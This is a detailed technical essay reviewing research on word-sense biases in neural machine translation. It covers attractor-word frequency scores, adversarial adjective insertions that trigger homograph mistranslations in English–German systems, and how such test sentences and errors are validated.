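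Under PPMI, by contrast, "hot" and "1988" nearly cancel out, because PPMI doesn't reward a word for being common. Suppose the counts come from 1,000 sentence pairs, 600 about the season and 400 about water. "Hot" occurs in 200 of them, so its ratio for water is 0.18 / (0.2 × 0.4) = 2.25. For "1988" and the season, the ratio is 0.04 / (0.04 × 0.6) = 1.67. The difference for the whole sentence is −0.08 with the printed formula and +0.01 with a base-2 logarithm, so the logarithm can change which sense scores higher. Anyone reproducing the PPMI results should check which version the code uses. The script that computes the values is extract_attractor_terms.py, in Emelin's repository *detecting_wsd_biases_for_nmt*.

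### Does the score predict errors?

Emelin and colleagues trained three types of network on each of the two collections. One was a Transformer, the design behind most current language models. The others were an LSTM, an older design that reads a sentence word by word, and a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words in layers. All six models had between 60 and 67 million parameters, very small by today's standards.

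The test sentences came mainly from the fifth of the data held back from training. Each contained one of the homographs and had at least ten tokens. A translation counted as an error if its German word for the homograph belonged to a different sense cluster from the word used in the human translation.

| Score of the sentence | Correlation with errors, across the six models |
|---|---|
| Frequency, right sense | −0.47 to −0.66 |
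| Frequency, strongest wrong sense | 0.33 to 0.42 |
| Frequency difference | 0.69 to 0.73 |
| PPMI, right sense | −0.50 to −0.70 |
| PPMI, strongest wrong sense | 0.47 to 0.60 |
| PPMI difference | 0.63 to 0.71 |
| Sentence length | −0.01 to 0.02 |

The frequency difference had the strongest correlation in every case. Sentence length had almost none, so the score isn't just a proxy for length. Weak association with the right sense also predicted errors somewhat better than strong association with the wrong one. A sentence whose words have rarely accompanied the right sense can therefore be at risk of mistranslation even if it contains no word as misleading as "hot".

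These figures are rank-biserial correlations, computed over every possible pair of one mistranslated and one correctly translated sentence. The correlation is the share of pairs in which the mistranslated sentence has the higher score, minus the share in which it has the lower score.

For the Transformer trained on subtitles, the frequency difference gave a correlation of 0.708. If there are no ties, *f* and *u* add up to 1, so *f* is 0.854 and *u* is 0.146. Someone who saw one sentence of each kind and guessed that the higher-scoring one was the mistranslation would be right about 85% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.

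Errors were uncommon overall, so the 85% figure doesn't mean that 85% of high-scoring sentences were mistranslated. The paper's appendix lists thresholds that depend on each model's error rate, and working backwards from them gives a rate of about 8% for the Transformer on subtitles and 4% on news. The highest rate was about 15%, for the convolutional network on subtitles.

Emelin and colleagues use those thresholds to decide which correlations are strong. They set the threshold for "large" at 0.15 to 0.27, depending on the model, arguing that rare errors make the correlation smaller. That adjustment looks unnecessary, because *f* and *u* are shares of pairs and don't depend on how many sentences are in each group. The conclusion holds without it, though a conventional "large" effect would be about 0.43 on this scale, assuming two normally distributed groups with means 0.8 standard deviations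 apart.

### Finding hard sentences in ordinary text

A score like this is useful if it can pick out hard sentences before anyone translates them. Emelin and colleagues took the 3,000 test sentences with the highest frequency difference in each domain, and another 3,000 at random. All were natural, unaltered sentences.

The models made up to 6.1 times as many errors on the high-scoring sentences as on the random ones. The best accuracy on random sentences was 96%. The Transformer, which did best on the high-scoring sentences, got 77% to 82% of them right. A tester who checked the translations of 1,000 high-scoring sentences by hand would find roughly 180 to 230 errors, compared with perhaps 40 to 80 for 1,000 random sentences.

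Selecting sentences by raw counts favours common homographs. The difference in counts can be much larger for "change" than for "hoe", so a few common nouns could fill much of the set. Emelin and colleagues mention no limit on sentences per homograph here, though they allowed at most 1,000 when they later built a set of altered sentences. Ranking sentences separately for each homograph would avoid the problem.

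Campolungo, Pasini and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Disambiguation Biases in NMT by Leveraging Explicit Word Sense Information*, reused the 3,000 news-domain sentences. Their own Transformer, trained on similar data without these sentences, mistranslated the homograph in 12.27% of them. The 2020 Transformers had much higher error rates, so the set's difficulty depends partly on how each model was trained.

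They couldn't fairly test two well-known public models, OPUS and MBart-50, because both had been trained on the sentences. The language models of 2026 probably have been too, since the sentences and their translations come from public collections, so a correct answer might be memorized. For current systems, the counts are probably more useful for writing new sentences than for choosing existing ones.

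### Is it only a matter of rare meanings?

A simpler explanation for these results is that the score might only be detecting that the right sense is rare. If "spring" means the season in ten times as many training pairs as it means the device, nearly every word will have a higher count for the season. A sentence about the device will then get a positive difference almost regardless of its other words. Translation systems were already known to do worse on rare senses. If rarity explains the results, a tester could skip the attractors and simply collect sentences with rare senses.

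Emelin and colleagues checked this by building another set of 3,000 sentences in each domain, giving priority to the rarest senses of each homograph. This set shared 72.6% of its sentences with the high-scoring set for subtitles and 64.4% for news. They concluded that the score partly reflects how rare a sense is but also contains information beyond rarity.

The overlap supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The score selected 821 subtitle sentences and 1,068 news sentences that the rarity rule did not, but the paper doesn't report how often the models failed on them. It also gives no error rate for the rare-sense set. If the models did just as badly there, counting attractors would add little to the search for errors. The repository includes a script that correlates errors with sense frequency alone, but the paper doesn't report the result.

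The PPMI figures are better evidence that context matters. Dividing by P(s) removes most of the advantage that frequent senses have, and the PPMI difference still correlates with errors at 0.63 to 0.71. Some effect of rarity may remain, because more words never appear with a rare sense in the training data, and each of those words scores 0.

A cleaner comparison would keep the sense fixed. For example, if we compare only sentences in which "spring" means the season, the rarity of the correct sense doesn't vary. If models still mistranslate "spring" more often in high-scoring sentences than in low-scoring ones, rarity can't be the reason. Emelin and colleagues could have made this comparison with their data for any homograph with enough errors.

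### What the correlation leaves open

Even if context matters, the correlation doesn't prove that the models learned a shortcut, because mistakes in the human translations could produce some of it. Suppose a subtitle mentions bathing in a hot spring, and the translator wrongly used *Frühling*, the season. The sentence gets a high score because its other words point to water, but the procedure treats the season as the right answer and counts a model that correctly writes *Quelle* as wrong. This pair therefore raises the correlation. An error by the word aligner can have the same effect. Emelin and colleagues acknowledge that subtitle data can be noisy, but they don't estimate how many of the recorded errors are of this kind.

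Other errors may be reasonable guesses, as *Quelle* is in "We loved the hot spring" even when the speaker means the season. The correlation doesn't distinguish such a sentence from "the hot spring of 1988", where the year indicates the season. It therefore shows that errors are concentrated where the counts mislead, but not that the models ignored better evidence in those sentences.

The score also can't show which word a model depends on. Words that appear with a given sense tend to appear with each other, as "hot", "water" and "bath" do, and the model may depend on any of them or on the general topic.

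Changing one word in a sentence avoids most of these difficulties. The homograph "spring" means the season in both "the spring of 1988" and "the hot spring of 1988", so if a system translates only the first correctly, neither rarity nor a bad human translation can explain the difference.

### When the training data are secret

Most developers of commercial systems don't publish their training data. Martelli, Perrella and colleagues (2024), in *DIBIMT*, raise this as an objection to the 2020 method. Their own test set consists of dictionary examples that annotators checked by hand. A tester can use other sources to estimate what a system has learned, though each has its own errors.

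The closest substitute is public parallel text, which allows the same procedure, but the system may have learned from different kinds of text. Raganato and colleagues saw a sign of this problem when they tested systems from a 2019 translation competition, most of which had probably been tuned for news. For some language pairs, these systems did much worse on senses that occurred mainly in film subtitles than on others. Public online translators were less affected, probably because they had been trained on a wider range of text. Counts from subtitles alone could therefore be a poor guide to a system trained mostly on news, and vice versa.

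Nobody seems to have measured how much the substitution reduces accuracy. Emelin and colleagues could have done so by using the subtitle counts to predict the errors of the news models, but they report correlations only for models and counts from the same domain. A tester could run this experiment with small open models before relying on public counts. It would also be sensible to count in several different collections and keep only the attractors that are strong in all of them.

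A language model learns mostly from text in one language, so parallel text may be the wrong place to measure what its training data favour. It is easy to count how often "hot" appears near "spring" in English web pages, but there is no German translation to show which sense of "spring" the writer meant. A program that labels word senses could supply that information, but it would make mistakes. Campolungo and colleagues ran one such program, EWISER, on 1,847 of the high-scoring sentences. It chose the wrong sense in 13.7% of them, compared with 11.9% for their ordinary translation model. They suggest this is partly because EWISER was trained on news from the 1960s and dictionary-style definitions. Such errors could also bias the counts. If a program takes "the hot spring of 1988" to mean a water source, it adds a false example of the link between "hot" and water, which makes the artifact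 look stronger than it is.

Sense-frequency lists are easier to use but contain much less information. WordNet, an English dictionary database, ranks the senses of a word by how often they occur in SemCor, a text collection with hand-labelled senses. Martelli and colleagues use this ranking to see whether systems replace a rare sense with a more common one. The ranking can help a tester choose a rare sense, but it contains no attractors, so the tester can't use it to find additions like "hot".

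The ranking may also be wrong for a modern system. Pasini, Scozzafava and Scarlini (2020) point out in *CluBERT* that there is too little sense-labelled text to estimate reliably how common each sense is. SemCor's text also dates from the 1960s, when "mouse" almost always meant an animal.

These errors affect passes and failures differently. If a test sentence makes clear that "spring" means the season and the system writes *Quelle*, that is a mistranslation no matter why the tester added "hot". If the system translates the sentence correctly, the tester can't tell whether it did so despite a misleading pattern in its training data or because the pattern wasn't there. When the counts come from text other than the system's training data, the claim that the training data caused a failure is still a hypothesis.

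## Writing perturbed sentences without querying the system

Counts from the training data can also show how to make an easy sentence hard. If "hot" occurs with the water sense of "spring" far more often than with the season, adding "hot" to a sentence about the season should make a mistranslation more likely. Emelin and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure with four steps:

1. Select seed sentences, which are natural sentences whose context makes the meaning of the homograph clear.
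2. Find adjectives that are attractors for a wrong sense but can also describe the right one.
3. Insert one of these adjectives, or put it in place of an adjective that is already there.
4. Rank the perturbed sentences by how strongly the new adjective favours the wrong sense.

No step needs a translation from the system under test.

### Starting from easy sentences

Emelin and colleagues took the seeds from the same pool of sentences they had used to test the bias score. All were at least ten tokens long, because a shorter sentence may not contain enough context to determine the meaning.

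The next filter used BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. Emelin and colleagues hid the German word for the homograph in the human translation and had a German version of BERT predict it. If BERT gave a wrong sense the highest probability, they dropped the sentence, since its context might be too vague. Without this filter, many recorded errors could be reasonable guesses, like *Quelle* for "We loved the hot spring".

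This filter may have passed some sentences that are ambiguous in English, because it checks the German sentence, where grammar can reveal the intended meaning. In *im ___ 1988*, the word *im* fits a masculine noun such as *Frühling* but not a feminine one such as *Quelle*, so BERT could rule out the water source without using the year, although the English sentence contains no such clue.

Finally, they removed the 10% of sentences whose words already pointed most strongly to a wrong sense. A system may well mistranslate these even without the added adjective, which then has nothing to change. Removing more would have reduced such errors further, but the remaining sentences would have had such strong clues to the right sense that one adjective could hardly outweigh them.

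### Adding one adjective

The added word is always an adjective because English adjectives can usually stand before a noun without breaking the grammar. It can go next to the homograph or another noun, and it can be inserted or replace an existing word. In these examples, "spring" means the season, and the new adjective is an attractor for the water source sense.

| Change | Seed | Perturbed sentence |
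|---|---|---|
| Insertion at the homograph | During this spring, he planted another tree | During this **first** spring, he planted another tree |
| Replacement at the homograph | A new spring will conquer the dark nights | A **hot** spring will conquer the dark nights |
| Insertion at another noun | Come the spring, I will be invading the country | Come the spring, I will be invading the **whole** country |
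| Replacement at another noun | After a long, fallow winter, spring has come | After a long, **eternal** winter, spring has come |

Replacing a word can remove a clue to the right sense as well as add a clue to the wrong one. One news sentence described "one positive note" in a set of economic figures. When "small" replaced "positive", a Transformer changed its translation of "note" from *Anmerkung*, a remark, to *Schein*, a banknote.

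Many attractors would make the seed sentence nonsensical. "Flying" is an attractor for the animal sense of "bat", but a flying bat makes little sense in a story about baseball, while a huge bat is fine. Emelin and colleagues therefore ran a grammar parser over the English training text and listed the adjectives that described each noun, with a separate list for each sense of a homograph. They inserted "hot" before "spring" in a sentence about the season only if "hot" described that sense of "spring" somewhere in the training text. They modified other nouns only with adjectives that had described those nouns in the training text.

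This condition also makes the test fairer, because the adjective is compatible with the right meaning. But it excludes adjectives found only with the wrong sense, which may be the most misleading ones. It also relies on the human translations to identify the senses, so a wrong translation can put an unsuitable adjective on the list.

Emelin and colleagues excluded comparatives and superlatives, left compound nouns unchanged, and tried to avoid placing the new word next to another adjective, because English restricts the order of adjectives. They made only one change per sentence to keep its meaning close to the original.

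The last check on the wording used GPT-2, an English language model from 2019, to calculate each sentence's perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p(token) over the sentence)

Improbable wording has a high perplexity. They rejected a perturbed sentence if its perplexity was more than 20% above that of its seed. A relative limit makes sense because some subtitles are already odd, and an absolute one would exclude them regardless of the adjective.

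The limit is looser for long sentences, though, because perplexity averages over all the tokens, which dilutes the effect of one strange word. If the seed has a perplexity of 50, an insertion may make a ten-token sentence up to about 370 times less probable, and a 40-token sentence up to about 88,000 times. Filtering with GPT-2 could thus reject an adjective in a subtitle but accept an equally strange one in a long news sentence. Someone repeating the procedure today could use a much better language model, or a fixed limit on the improbability of the new word. If the system under test is itself a language model, a different one has to do the filtering, or the test set is no longer model-agnostic.

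### From car trunk to footwear

One of the seeds was the subtitle "The driver gets out, opens the boot, takes some flowers out to deliver". The sentence is long enough, at 13 words, and the driver and the flowers leave little doubt that "boot" has its British meaning, the trunk of a car. A Transformer trained on subtitles correctly translated it as *Kofferraum*.

To qualify, "large" must have described a car's boot at least once in the training data. It also occurs with "boot" in the footwear sense, which makes it an attractor for that sense. The procedure inserted "large" before "boot", and the sentence passed the perplexity check. The Transformer now translated "boot" as footwear, producing *öffnet den großen Stiefel*, and the rest of the German sentence stayed the same.

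To a human reader, "large" hardly suggests footwear, and "large boot" isn't a fixed expression like "hot spring". Many of the published examples are like this. An LSTM correctly translated "cases" as *Kisten* (boxes) in a question about charging someone for five cases of vodka. When "closed" was inserted before "cases", it wrote *fünf geschlossene Fälle Wodka*, or five closed legal cases of vodka, even though "of vodka" directly follows "cases".

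Other examples are less convincing. In "I'm just gonna write a high note, and then we'll go", the inserted "high" changed the translation of "note" from *Zettel* (a piece of paper) to *Ton* (a musical tone). A human translator might well choose *Ton* too, because "high" can describe a musical note but hardly a piece of paper. The automatic checks let through an adjective that arguably changed the meaning.

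### What counts as a success

An attack succeeds only if the system translates the homograph correctly in the seed but uses the sense favoured by the adjective in the perturbed sentence. The *attack success rate* is the share of perturbed sentences on which the attack succeeds. If the Transformer had copied the English word as *Boot*, which is German for "boat", the translation would have been wrong but the attack would not have counted as a success, because the counts for "boot" don't link "large" to a boat.

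Earlier researchers typically judged attacks on translation by the fall in BLEU, a much weaker standard because BLEU can fall even when the system translates the perturbed sentence correctly. If the original German translation of the boot sentence serves as the reference, it scores 100. A correct translation of the perturbed sentence, with *den großen Kofferraum*, scores only 84, because *großen* isn't in the reference. The mistranslation with *den großen Stiefel* scores 78. Most of the fall comes from the added adjective, and the error lowers the score by only 6 points.

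Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, found another problem with BLEU. Their German–English system scored about 32 on clean text. Inserting a random character into every word lowered this to 4.3, and choosing the most damaging insertions lowered it only slightly further, to 3.9. Random swaps of neighbouring characters did slightly more damage than chosen ones. A fall in BLEU on such a fragile system is a poor measure of an attack's quality, so they recommended judging attacks by whether they achieve a specific goal.

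Other researchers have used stricter standards too. One type of attack in *Seq2Sick* (2018) succeeds only when every word on a chosen list appears in the output. Merkhofer, Henderson and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Translation Using Paraphrase*, kept a general measure of quality but deducted the change to the source:

S = 1 + relative fall in translation quality − loss of similarity between the original and altered source

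They counted an attack as successful if S was above 1. This screens out edits that harm the translation only because they changed the source. But a test for a particular shortcut must also establish whether "boot" was translated as footwear or the damage was elsewhere in the sentence, and S can't distinguish the two.

### How often the attack worked

A seed usually produced several perturbed sentences. Emelin and colleagues ended up with about 500,000 for subtitles and 3.9 million for news, although the subtitle collection has three times as many sentence pairs. Most subtitles are too short for the ten-token minimum, and longer sentences have more nouns to attach an adjective to.

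They then had the three models in each domain translate the whole pool to learn which perturbed sentences caused errors. The best predictor was the frequency difference of the adjective alone. For "hot", using the invented counts from earlier, that difference is 180 − 20 = 160.

The rank-biserial correlation between this difference and success was 0.26 to 0.44, depending on the model. Given one successful and one failed attack, the difference would therefore identify the successful one 63% to 72% of the time. The score of a whole sentence predicted errors in natural text considerably better. One likely reason is that the adjective's score doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence. "Hot" gets the same 160 whether the seed contains three strong clues to the season or only one. Ranking by the score of the whole perturbed sentence might work better, but Emelin and colleagues didn't report trying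 it.

Changes next to the homograph succeeded most often, so Emelin and colleagues used only those for the final test set in each domain. Each set contained the 10,000 sentences whose adjectives had the highest frequency difference, with at most 1,000 per homograph. The success rates ranged from 4.62% to 24.39% across the six models. The subtitle models were more vulnerable than the news models. The researchers suggest this could be because the subtitle models were weaker or because subtitles are noisier training data.

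This final selection depended indirectly on the tested systems. Emelin and colleagues ranked individual sentences without using any translations, but they chose to use the frequency difference and changes next to the homograph after seeing what worked on the same models. The effect is probably small, because they chose among a few general rules rather than millions of sentences. A tester who applies their rules to a new system avoids the problem.

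### Why random selection is the necessary control

A success rate of 24% doesn't by itself show that the counts had anything to do with the errors. Perhaps the Transformer gave nearly equal probability to *Kofferraum* and *Stiefel*, and any adjective before "boot" would have changed the translation. The system would then be fragile, but not because of the association between "large" and footwear.

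Emelin and colleagues therefore drew another 10,000 perturbed sentences at random from the pool in each domain. These sentences had passed the same filters and also contained adjectives that were attractors for a wrong sense, but had not been selected for a high frequency difference. The selected sentences succeeded up to 4.25 times as often as the random ones, so the strength of the association seems to matter.

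The association may account for only part of the factor of 4.25. As described, the random sentences came from the whole pool, which includes changes at other nouns, whereas the selected sentences all had the change next to the homograph. The factor would then combine the effects of ranking and position.

Some of the published figures don't fit that description, however. The thresholds in the appendix imply a success rate of about 3% for the whole subtitle pool. But if selection raised the success rate by at most a factor of 4.25, the model with the 24.39% success rate must have failed in the predicted way on at least 5.7% of the random sentences, which is too far above 3% to be chance in a sample of 10,000. Perhaps the random sets were also limited to changes next to the homograph, which would make the comparison cleaner than the description suggests.

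Rare senses complicate this result too, because the ranking favours seeds in which the correct sense is rare, and a system may switch away from a rare sense more easily whatever the adjective. Rarity affects the PPMI difference less, and that measure still correlates positively with success, though more weakly (0.17 to 0.31). Rarity therefore probably explains only part of the result.

A comparison within each seed would be a better test. For the boot sentence, a tester could insert "large" in one version and an adjective that occurs about equally often with both senses in another. Both versions would then have the same seed, the same rarity of sense and the same position of the change. Since most seeds produced several perturbed sentences, Emelin and colleagues probably already had the translations for this.

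### What access to the system adds

Before 2020, most attacks on translation systems used the system itself to find harmful changes. Ebrahimi and colleagues used the gradients of a system that reads text character by character to estimate how much every possible single-character change would raise the loss. This took one forward and one backward pass. The estimates correlated with the true increases at 0.61, which was good enough to rank the candidates.

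Gradients helped most when the attack had a specific goal. To remove a chosen word from the English translation of a German sentence, the gradient-based search changed 1.9 characters on average, compared with 6.5 for random changes, and made about 1,900 queries instead of 7,800. In one example, changing *Psychotherapeut* to *Psy6hothearpeiut* turned "therapist" into "psychopath" in the output. The error is serious, but we can't tell from the misspelling which pattern in the training data caused it, if any did.

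Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, replaced whole words instead. For each word to be replaced, they took the ten most probable candidates according to a language model. They then compared embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in the network, and chose the candidate whose difference from the original word was closest to the direction that raises the loss. They also altered the translation that the network reads during training, using the network's own output probabilities to help find candidates.

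They wanted to train a more robust system, so they kept the original translation as the correct answer for the altered sentence. Doing this in a test is risky, because a probable replacement can change the sentence's meaning. Their opening example changes "he" to "she", which should change the translation.

Choosing edits by trial and error on finished translations takes many queries. Merkhofer and colleagues ran a version of *Seq2Sick* that works this way, and it needed an average of 285 translations per sentence when it could compare them with a human reference. They also tried their own paraphrase-based attack on eight systems and checked whether edits chosen for one system worked on the other seven. Of the 56 combinations, 16 met their standard for success when they used human translations to choose the edits, and only 2 did when they didn't.

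A tester with access to the system can therefore attack it efficiently, which is useful for finding its worst failures. Sentences written from counts in the training data cause errors less often, but each comes with a prediction of which wrong word will appear and a reason for expecting it. The tester can also give the same sentences to any number of systems, though different systems will not necessarily fail on the same ones. Emelin and colleagues didn't compare their success rates directly with those of earlier attacks, because the attacks differed too much in their access to the system and their standards of success.

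### Limits of the procedure

Emelin and colleagues tested only translation from English into German. They expect the method to work for other languages if systems for those languages rely on the same kind of association, but each new language needs its own sense clusters and version of the BERT filter. The list of homographs also changes. French, for example, uses *lettre* for both senses of "letter", so a French translation would hide any confusion between them.

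The procedure also covers only nouns. Many verbs are just as ambiguous, but adjectives can't modify them, and changing a verb's object instead often changes which meaning is right. For example, "charge the customer" and "charge the battery" need different verbs in German.

The need for training data is a bigger obstacle for commercial systems. The procedure uses the data to rank the adjectives and to check that an adjective has described the right sense before. If the counts come from other text, the check still works because it concerns normal English usage. The ranking is less reliable, since an adjective strongly associated with the wrong sense in public subtitles may not have that association in the data the system learned from.

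## Checking that the sentences are fair and the errors real

A perturbed sentence can appear to expose a shortcut that isn't there. The added adjective may have changed the meaning of the homograph, as "high" arguably did with "note", in which case the new translation is reasonable. Or the program that marks the translations may have counted a correct one as wrong. It makes sense to check the sentences first, because an unfair sentence is uninformative however accurately its translation is marked.

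### Edits that change the right answer

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, proposed that a fair attack should preserve the source sentence's meaning but destroy the translation's. They point out that without the first condition, changing "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly" would count as an attack, even though a good system should translate the two sentences differently. Their measure of success is equivalent to the score S that Merkhofer and colleagues later used, so a value above 1 means that the translation lost more meaning than the source did.

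Michel and colleagues measured the losses on both sides with chrF, which compares short runs of characters. On pairs of French sentences, chrF had a correlation of 0.59 with human similarity ratings, compared with 0.42 for BLEU. They then attacked systems translating Czech, German and French into English, replacing three words per sentence. When the attack could choose any replacement words, the score stayed below 1 in 11 of 12 combinations of system and language. One edit turned *Pourquoi faire cela ?* ("Why do this?") into *construisant faire cela ?* ("building do this?"). Swapping letters inside words did less harm to the source, and the score was above 1 in all 12 combinations.

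Attacks on text classifiers had the same weakness. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replace words with supposed synonyms until the classifier changes its answer. Judges rated from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserved the meaning. The target was an average of at least 4, but TextFooler got 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler turned a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found that 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's had more errors than the originals.

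They then tightened TextFooler's limits on changes of meaning and added the grammar checker. The attack's success rate fell from 85–95%, depending on the dataset, to 5–15%. The grammar checker caused little of this fall, since removing it raised the rate by less than two points. Some of the lost successes may have been fair, because an automatic limit on similarity also rejects some harmless replacements. But *Elephant in the Room* (2020) also found that most attacks fooled the classifiers with text that was often unnatural and no longer matched its original label.

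The strictness of the checks can reverse a comparison between attacks. Earlier papers reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for GeneticAttack. When Morris and colleagues applied the same checks to both, GeneticAttack's method of searching for replacements did slightly better. Success rates from two test sets are therefore hard to compare unless their builders checked the sentences the same way.

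### Adding a word without changing the sense

Perturbed sentences with an extra adjective fail Michel and colleagues' criterion by design, because the adjective changes the meaning. When "boot" becomes "large boot", a correct German translation has to include *großen*. On their 0-to-5 scale, the boot sentence and its perturbed version would probably score 3, which means the key information is the same but the details differ.

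For this kind of test, only the sense of the homograph has to stay the same. Michel and colleagues allow for this, noting that a tester can extend the framework to other attacks by changing what the similarity scores measure. A general score such as chrF isn't suitable because it compares characters, not senses. "We loved the long spring" and "We loved the hot spring" share most of their characters, but the likely sense of "spring" is different. Adding "large" to the boot sentence also changes few characters, but the sense stays the same.

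The tester should therefore show human judges only the perturbed sentence and ask "What does 'boot' mean in this sentence?" rather than "Do these two sentences mean the same?" The judges should also say whether the English sounds natural, because a system may fail on strange wording regardless of the adjective's associations.

### What two judges made of the 2020 sentences

Emelin and colleagues asked two bilingual judges both questions about 1,000 perturbed sentences, drawn at random from their final test sets, and 1,000 regular sentences. For each sentence, the judges saw two groups of German words and chose the group that matched the homograph. They could also answer "both" or "none". Their error rate was 11.23% for the perturbed sentences and 11.45% for the regular ones. Agreement between the judges, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.7:

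κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, so 0.7 is fairly good.

Emelin and colleagues conclude that the perturbed sentences are about as ambiguous as natural sentences that tend to cause errors. The regular sentences in this comparison came from the sets with the highest frequency differences, which were unusually hard for the models, but the seeds had passed filters meant to ensure a clear context. If the judges would have misread only 5% of the seeds, the adjectives more than doubled the ambiguity, and this comparison couldn't reveal it. Showing each seed to one judge with its adjective and to another without it would have revealed the increase.

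The wrong option for the perturbed sentences was always the sense that the adjective suggests, while the regular sentences had a randomly chosen wrong sense. The judges did equally well on both despite the more tempting alternative, which supports the view that the perturbed sentences are fair.

A more serious problem is that the judges saw a sample of all the perturbed sentences, not just the successful attacks. If people tend to misread the same sentences that systems mistranslate, the 11% that the judges misread could include a large share of the successful attacks. For the least vulnerable model, with a success rate of 4.62%, the 11% could in principle include all of them. The published examples make this unlikely, since nobody would read "five closed cases of vodka" as court cases. Still, a tester with limited time for human checks should check the successful attacks.

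The judges also rated how natural each sentence was, from 1 to 5. The instructions suggested a 4 or 5 for a sentence about eating ten pancakes, a 3 or 4 for green pancakes, and a 1 or 2 for "late pancakes". The perturbed sentences averaged 3.94 and the regular ones 4.18. The judges agreed very little (weighted kappa 0.17), so individual ratings are too unreliable to justify discarding particular sentences. The difference in averages is easier to believe, because random disagreement largely cancels out over 1,000 sentences. Some of the published sentences sound odd, such as "After winter delivered an early dose of natural spring last week". The rest of that sentence is about temperatures, so "spring" can only be the season, but few people would call it "natural spring".

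Finally, Emelin and colleagues used a grammar checker and found that 1.04% of the perturbed subtitles and 2.04% of the perturbed news sentences were less grammatical than their seeds. These rates are far lower than those for TextFooler and GeneticAttack, as expected when the only change is an adjective before a noun. A grammar checker would not flag "late pancakes", so the result is little evidence that the sentences make sense.

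### The vampire bat

Some sentences about sport ended up containing a "vampire bat". The procedure should have prevented this, because it inserted a word only if the training data contained an example of that word describing the homograph in the right sense. Emelin and colleagues blame mistakes in the human translations. If a subtitle mentions a vampire bat but its German translation has *Schläger*, the sports equipment, the program records "vampire" as a suitable description of a baseball bat. The program must also have wrongly classified "vampire" as an adjective.

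A single bad translation is enough, since the rule requires only one example. The later ranking makes the problem worse because it selects the words with the largest frequency differences, which tends to bring such mistakes into the final set. "Vampire", for example, probably occurs many times with the animal and perhaps once, by mistake, with the sports equipment. If the system then translates "bat" as *Fledermaus*, the animal, the attack counts as a success, although "vampire bat" is the ordinary name of an animal.

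Requiring, say, five examples with the right sense would remove most of these cases, though it would also remove some rare but suitable adjectives. A tester could also read the list of adjectives for each sense, which is much less work than reading the sentences, because one bad adjective can spoil hundreds of sentences.

### Looking up the translated word

Once the sentences are fair, the tester has to decide which translations are wrong. Emelin and colleagues did this with the same word aligner and sense clusters they had used to sort the training data. The method needs only the finished translations, an aligner and a list of German words for each sense. It takes little computing, so they could mark millions of translations.

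The lookup depends on the quality of the list. In one of their published successes, adding "full" before "record" in a sentence about Ornette Coleman's record "Free Jazz" made a Transformer change *Platte* to *Aufzeichnung*, which they counted as the sense of a written document. But *Aufzeichnung* can also mean a sound recording, so a German reader would probably understand the sentence correctly. The lookup can also fail on German compounds. The same Transformer translated "an early dose of spring" as *eine frühe Frühjahrsdosis*, and a program that looks for an exact match with *Frühjahr* would miss it inside the longer word.

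Raganato and colleagues used a simpler lookup for the 2019 translation competition. Their program searched the whole translation for any listed word, right or wrong. If it found none, it reduced the words to their dictionary forms and searched again. Even after the second search, about 31% of English–German translations contained no listed word. For this reason, they reported two scores:

precision = correct / (correct + incorrect)

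recall = correct / all sentences

Suppose a system translates 100 sentences, and the program finds a correct word in 60, an incorrect one in 9 and neither in 31. Precision is 87% and recall is 60%. The true share of correct translations could be anywhere from 60% to 91%, even if every match is right.

Searching without an aligner can also produce false matches. One of the test words is "watch", which should become *Wache* when it means guard duty and *Uhr* or *Armbanduhr* when it means a timepiece. "My watch began at three o'clock" is correctly translated as *Meine Wache begann um drei Uhr*, but the rule would count this as incorrect because it contains a word listed for each meaning. An aligner would link "watch" to *Wache* and ignore *Uhr*. Some later test sets avoid many of these mistakes with hand-written lists or a separate rule for each sentence.

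### Comparing probabilities

A missing synonym doesn't matter if the tester supplies the translations. This is the idea behind ContraWSD, a test set that Rios, Mascarell and Sennrich (2017) introduced in *Improving Word Sense Disambiguation in Neural Machine Translation with Sense Embeddings*. It contains German sentences with an ambiguous noun, such as *Schlange*, which can mean a snake or a queue. In one, a traveller takes out a passport and gets "in the line for Extranjeros". Rios and colleagues made wrong versions of the human translation by replacing "line" with "snake" and "serpent". They then calculated the probability that the system gives each version:

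log P(translation | source) = sum of log p(next word | source, earlier words of the translation)

The system passes if the human translation gets a higher probability than every wrong version. Two baseline systems passed on 71% of 7,243 sentences for German–English and 70% of 6,746 for German–French. People asked to choose the right translation for samples of 100 to 150 sentences scored about 96% and 93%. Some of their errors came from ambiguous sentences, such as *Sehen Sie die Muster?*, where *Muster* could mean "patterns" or "examples".

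Rios and colleagues included extra sentences with rare word senses, so the 70% isn't an estimate for ordinary text. For German–English, accuracy was 98% for senses that occurred more than 10,000 times in the training data and 31% for those that occurred at most 20 times.

A program made these wrong versions, but Rios and colleagues had cleaned the lists of ambiguous words and their translations by hand. Raganato and colleagues automated that step as well for their test suite, MuCoW, which has almost 240,000 sentence pairs across 11 language pairs. Three German–English models that scored between 78% and 87% on ContraWSD scored between 61% and 69% on MuCoW, though they ranked in the same order. MuCoW may be harder because its words and sentences are different. Its automatic clusters also sometimes separate synonyms, so a model that scores a synonym above the human translator's word is marked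 wrong even though the synonym is correct.

Grammar can instead inflate a system's score. The correct German for "in the hot spring of 1988" is *im heißen Frühling 1988*. Replacing only the noun gives the ungrammatical *im heißen Quelle 1988*. A system could pass the test by rejecting this version for its grammar, yet still write *in der heißen Quelle* when it translates the sentence itself. Rios and colleagues reduced this risk by matching singular with singular and, in French, masculine with masculine.

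The method doesn't examine the system's own translation, as both groups of researchers acknowledge. It also requires the probability of a sentence that the system may never have written, which many testers can't obtain. Raganato and colleagues noted in 2019 that online translators offered no way to get the probability of a given translation. An interface that reports probabilities only for the system's own output isn't enough. Testers could ask a commercial language model which of two translations is better, but that tests how it judges translations, not how it translates.

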